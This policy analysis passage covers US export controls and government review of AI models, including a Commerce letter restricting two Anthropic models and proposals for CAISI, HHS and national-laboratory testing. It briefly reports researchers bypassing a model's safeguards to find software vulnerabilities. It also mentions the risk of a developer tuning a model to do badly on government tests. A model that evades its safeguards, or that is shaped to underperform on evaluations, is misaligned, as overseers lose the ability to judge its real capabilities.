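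BIS sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export needs a license. BIS can therefore control a model without adding it to the Commerce Control List, asking for comments or consulting an advisory committee. The letter also covered people who used the models on Anthropic's servers, whereas the 2025 entry for model weights covered only the weights. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

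According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested other models, reported that several weaker ones, including competitors' models, could find the same vulnerabilities, and built a new filter. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30.

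In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the bureau had analyzed the models itself. He replied that CAISI, another part of Commerce, handled assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that Defense, State and Energy had not reviewed the letter, because BIS doesn't need their approval to send one. The notice withdrawing the controls cited BIS's own evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. BIS may therefore have relied on CAISI to assess the model and evaluated the diversion risks itself.

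CAISI's speed in this episode is encouraging. It tested the safeguards within the 18 days that the controls lasted, well within a reviewing department's deadline. But CAISI already knew the model and was checking a specific weakness, and Anthropic was losing business every day. CAISI would probably take longer to test an unfamiliar protein-design model.

The question of substitutes also came up in this case. The public evidence that weaker models could do the same thing came from Anthropic, which wanted the controls lifted. Anthropic may well have been right, but a reviewer would want CAISI or someone else to repeat the comparison.

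H.R. 8284 might not have changed what happened. The sponsors of the Senate version say the reform would send is-informed letters through the interagency process, but the House bill as introduced requires that process for licenses considered under a letter, not for the decision to send one. If BIS issued a license under a letter, the House bill would also end that letter 60 days later unless BIS had published its terms.

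#### Money, independence and access

CAISI's weaknesses are its small size and its instability. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since. CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

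CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with Commerce. Some critics told the Associated Press, in a report ABC News carried, that political officials might alter or suppress findings. Others thought that being nearer the President could bring CAISI more money and influence. For a license decision, the danger is that reviewers at Defense or Energy would receive a conclusion without the test data behind it, a risk they could reduce by insisting on the data.

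Congress may give CAISI more money. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it through fiscal 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought that amount was too low, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

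CAISI can also get some of its tests from outside. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark, the first from its partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A government reviewer could use a similar benchmark for biology, though specialist models would need their own tests.

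CAISI's dependence on voluntary access would be less of a problem in licensing than elsewhere, because a company that wants a license has a good reason to let the government test its model. BIS could ask for access as part of the application. Access is more of a problem for list decisions, because the developers whose models BIS might control have no such reason to help.

A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. The arrangement covers developers of the most advanced general models, so the protein-design company probably would not have dealt with CAISI before applying.

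### A standing seat for Health and Human Services

HHS could join license review if the President amended Executive Order 12981, as Clinton did for satellites, or if Congress changed the law. In December 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a bill to change the review process by giving Defense, State and Energy equal votes on the Operating Committee, with BIS breaking ties, according to Bloomberg's *US Lawmakers Target China With Export Controls, Sanctions Bills* (2023). The Operating Committee's chair still decides most cases alone.

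A seat for HHS would bring in people who know how outbreaks spread, which vaccines and treatments exist, and what ordinary biomedical research looks like. This is expertise in biological threat assessment, and Defense's scientists already have much of it. A seat would also let HHS appeal if Commerce ignored the harm a denial might do to public health.

Giving HHS a vote would also affect appeals at the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. To overturn a license for the protein-design model, Defense now needs the support of two of the other three departments. With HHS voting, Defense would need two of the other four. HHS could often cast the deciding vote on a biological case, either for or against the license.

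Exporters would object that a fifth department means more delay. *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, called the licensing backlog historic and proposed a firm 90-day limit on decisions. But HHS could hardly delay a license by responding slowly, since a department that answers late is treated as not objecting. The President could also limit the seat to items that BIS controls for biological reasons. Most exporters would then see no change, because most BIS licenses cover other items.

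The seat would give HHS no say if BIS decided that a model needed no license. In a 2023 report, summarized in Mondaq's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Releases Report On 90-Day Review Of BIS*, McCaul complained that BIS could make that decision alone, so that other agencies "might never have an opportunity" to offer their specialists' views. Officials familiar with the process also told his staff that BIS routinely ignored the agencies' advice on whether an item was controlled. The officials were anonymous and McCaul was campaigning for tougher controls on China, but the rules do let BIS decide alone. HHS would therefore need a say in classification as well.

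It would also need staff, because a part-time reviewer with nobody to consult after the department's 2025 job cuts would add little. Staffing could improve, as The Jerusalem Post reported in 2026 that the administration was reviving biosecurity work it had earlier cut (*Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*).

### National laboratories under agreement

Energy can already ask Lawrence Livermore or Los Alamos about a license application, but the laboratories have no deadline for answering and may have no budget for the work. Commerce and Energy could sign a standing agreement that funds a small team, sets a deadline for its answers and specifies how it would handle a company's model.

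Much of the gain would come from work done before any application arrived. A laboratory could choose a set of harmless proteins that resemble dangerous ones in the relevant ways, test the best free models on them, and keep the results. When the protein-design company applied, the team would run its model on the same set and compare the results. That might take days, while designing a test from scratch could use up the whole 30-day review. The team could also retrain the model on harmless viral data to see how quickly it improved, which is directly relevant to what the foreign laboratory plans to do.

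This is the only proposal that would put three of the four kinds of knowledge in one place. Laboratory staff with clearances could also discuss intelligence about the university with Energy's licensing officers. The stored results would help with list decisions too, by showing which models a given threshold would include.

Companies would have reason to worry about who examined their models. Livermore designs proteins, and the laboratories have worked with AI developers who might compete with an applicant. A company whose advantage lies in unpublished measurements might abandon a sale rather than send its model's weights to a rival design team.

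An agreement could deal with most of this. The team could test the model on the company's own servers, or the company could choose between two laboratories. Evaluators could also declare their past work with developers and stay out of those developers' cases. These safeguards would take time, and the company's staff might see which tests the evaluators ran. That would matter little for one application, but the company could then tune its next model to do badly on those tests.

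The other difficulty is funding. If few applications came in, a standing team would be idle much of the time unless it also worked for CAISI. The AI Action Plan already asks the Department of Energy to help develop the science of AI evaluation and to invest in testbeds, secure settings for trying out AI systems. Hopkins wants the testbeds to cover biological models and to share work with CAISI's evaluations. License testing could be a small part of that program.

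### Scientists on BIS's own staff

BIS has asked Congress for money to hire "specialized engineers and technical experts" for Export Administration, its licensing arm, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The request is part of the proposed budget for fiscal 2027. Most of the attention went to enforcement, where BIS wants $301 million, up from $122 million, and 370 more positions. It isn't clear whether any of the licensing experts would be biologists or know how to test a biological model. BIS may well hire chip engineers, since Kessler regards assessing models as CAISI's job.

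Even one person who had trained protein models could help. During BIS's first check of the application, that person would notice that the company had tested only drug design, and could ask for the missing tests before the other departments began their reviews. They could also help draft list entries, as BIS's chemical and biological scientists already do.

BIS would compete for these people with AI and drug companies that pay far more. Hopkins advises agencies to recruit AI specialists who know biology, or biologists who know AI, instead of generalists. The Action Plan's recruitment drive for AI researchers names CAISI and its parent institute, the Energy and Defense departments, and the intelligence agencies, but not BIS.

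BIS needs someone who can read a test report and knows whom to call at Livermore, not the best protein designer in the country. It could also borrow a scientist from CAISI or a laboratory for a year or two. The bigger risk is that a new hire would spend most of the day on applications for routine shipments of cultures and equipment, which make up most of the biological caseload.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary, bipartisan body created by Congress, has also urged the government to learn more about biology. The commission, which published its main report in April 2025, recommended treating biological data as a strategic resource and building testbeds to assess risks, according to Hopkins. Neither measure would put a scientist in BIS's licensing office, but a scientist there could send models to the testbeds for assessment.

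The commission has also highlighted a provision that would have the Director of National Intelligence produce a strategy for filling gaps in the government's knowledge of Chinese investment in American biotechnology companies. That could help BIS vet recipients, since a reviewer who knew which foreign groups were buying biotechnology firms might recognize a name on an application.

### When sharing test results needs a license

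Several of these proposals depend on people testing models for dangerous abilities and sharing the results, which existing export rules can hinder. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, by the lawyers Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (December 2025), explains how a company could break the law by testing its own model inside the United States.

The EAR control unpublished know-how for producing listed pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin. Testing whether a model can supply that know-how may produce some of it, in the model's answers or in the evaluators' report. Showing that report to a foreign colleague in the same office could then count as a deemed export and require a license.

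The exemption for published information often won't help. It doesn't cover a company's confidential test results, and even a model trained only on public data can combine that data into something new that may be controlled.

A second, stricter set of rules is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers. They cover military items, including biological agents modified for military use. A conversation with a foreign expert about how a model might help turn anthrax into a weapon could need State's approval. The EAR also forbid Americans anywhere to do anything they know may assist the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and his co-authors think honest safety testing should not count as such assistance, but BIS has not said so, and a cautious researcher might avoid the work.

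Many of the best evaluators are foreign. Approval can take a month or more, while developers try to finish tests in weeks. A company can wait, use only American evaluators, or take a legal risk. The lawyers worry that some companies will test less instead.

The problem is smaller for some nationalities. Under the EAR, exports of certain biological technology to members of the Australia Group need no license, which covers many British, Canadian and European experts. Another exception covers some work with foreign governments on biological defense. BIS and State can approve repeated sharing with named people over several years. But State's exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia leave out biological agents, so even a close ally's expert may need approval for the most sensitive material.

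These rules could delay the protein-design application. Suppose a reviewer asks for tests on pathogen proteins, and the company's best protein engineer is a citizen of Singapore, which is not in the Australia Group. The company might need one license to let her read the results and another to send the model abroad. The second application would be on hold while the company dealt with the first, and the customer might wait months.

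Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and State to act in two steps. The agencies would first publish guidance confirming that genuine biosecurity testing serves national security and does not violate the ban on assisting weapons programs. The guidance would also explain which licenses fit such work and promise quick answers to applications. The agencies would then create exceptions that let approved organizations share results with foreign specialists without seeking permission each time. These organizations might have to share only with people from low-risk countries, screen staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply both steps to chemical, nuclear and radiological testing too, since evaluators often do all of these together.

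An exception would create risks, because the same report that helps a developer fix a model would show a weapons program which questions to ask it, and an approved organization could misjudge an employee. The proposed conditions address these risks, though small university groups might find them hard to meet. The lawyers also see some value in the existing rules, because a developer whose public model gives controlled information to foreign users may be responsible for an illegal export and so has a reason to test carefully before release.

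OpenAI made a similar request to the White House in October 2025. It said export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorizations so that companies would not need a license for each test.

BIS does not appear to have published the guidance or created an exception since. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic briefly made safety research harder on the two models it covered, because its restrictions applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Unless BIS made an allowance that neither side has mentioned, foreign safety researchers in the United States would have needed a license to examine the safeguards that the government wanted Anthropic to fix.
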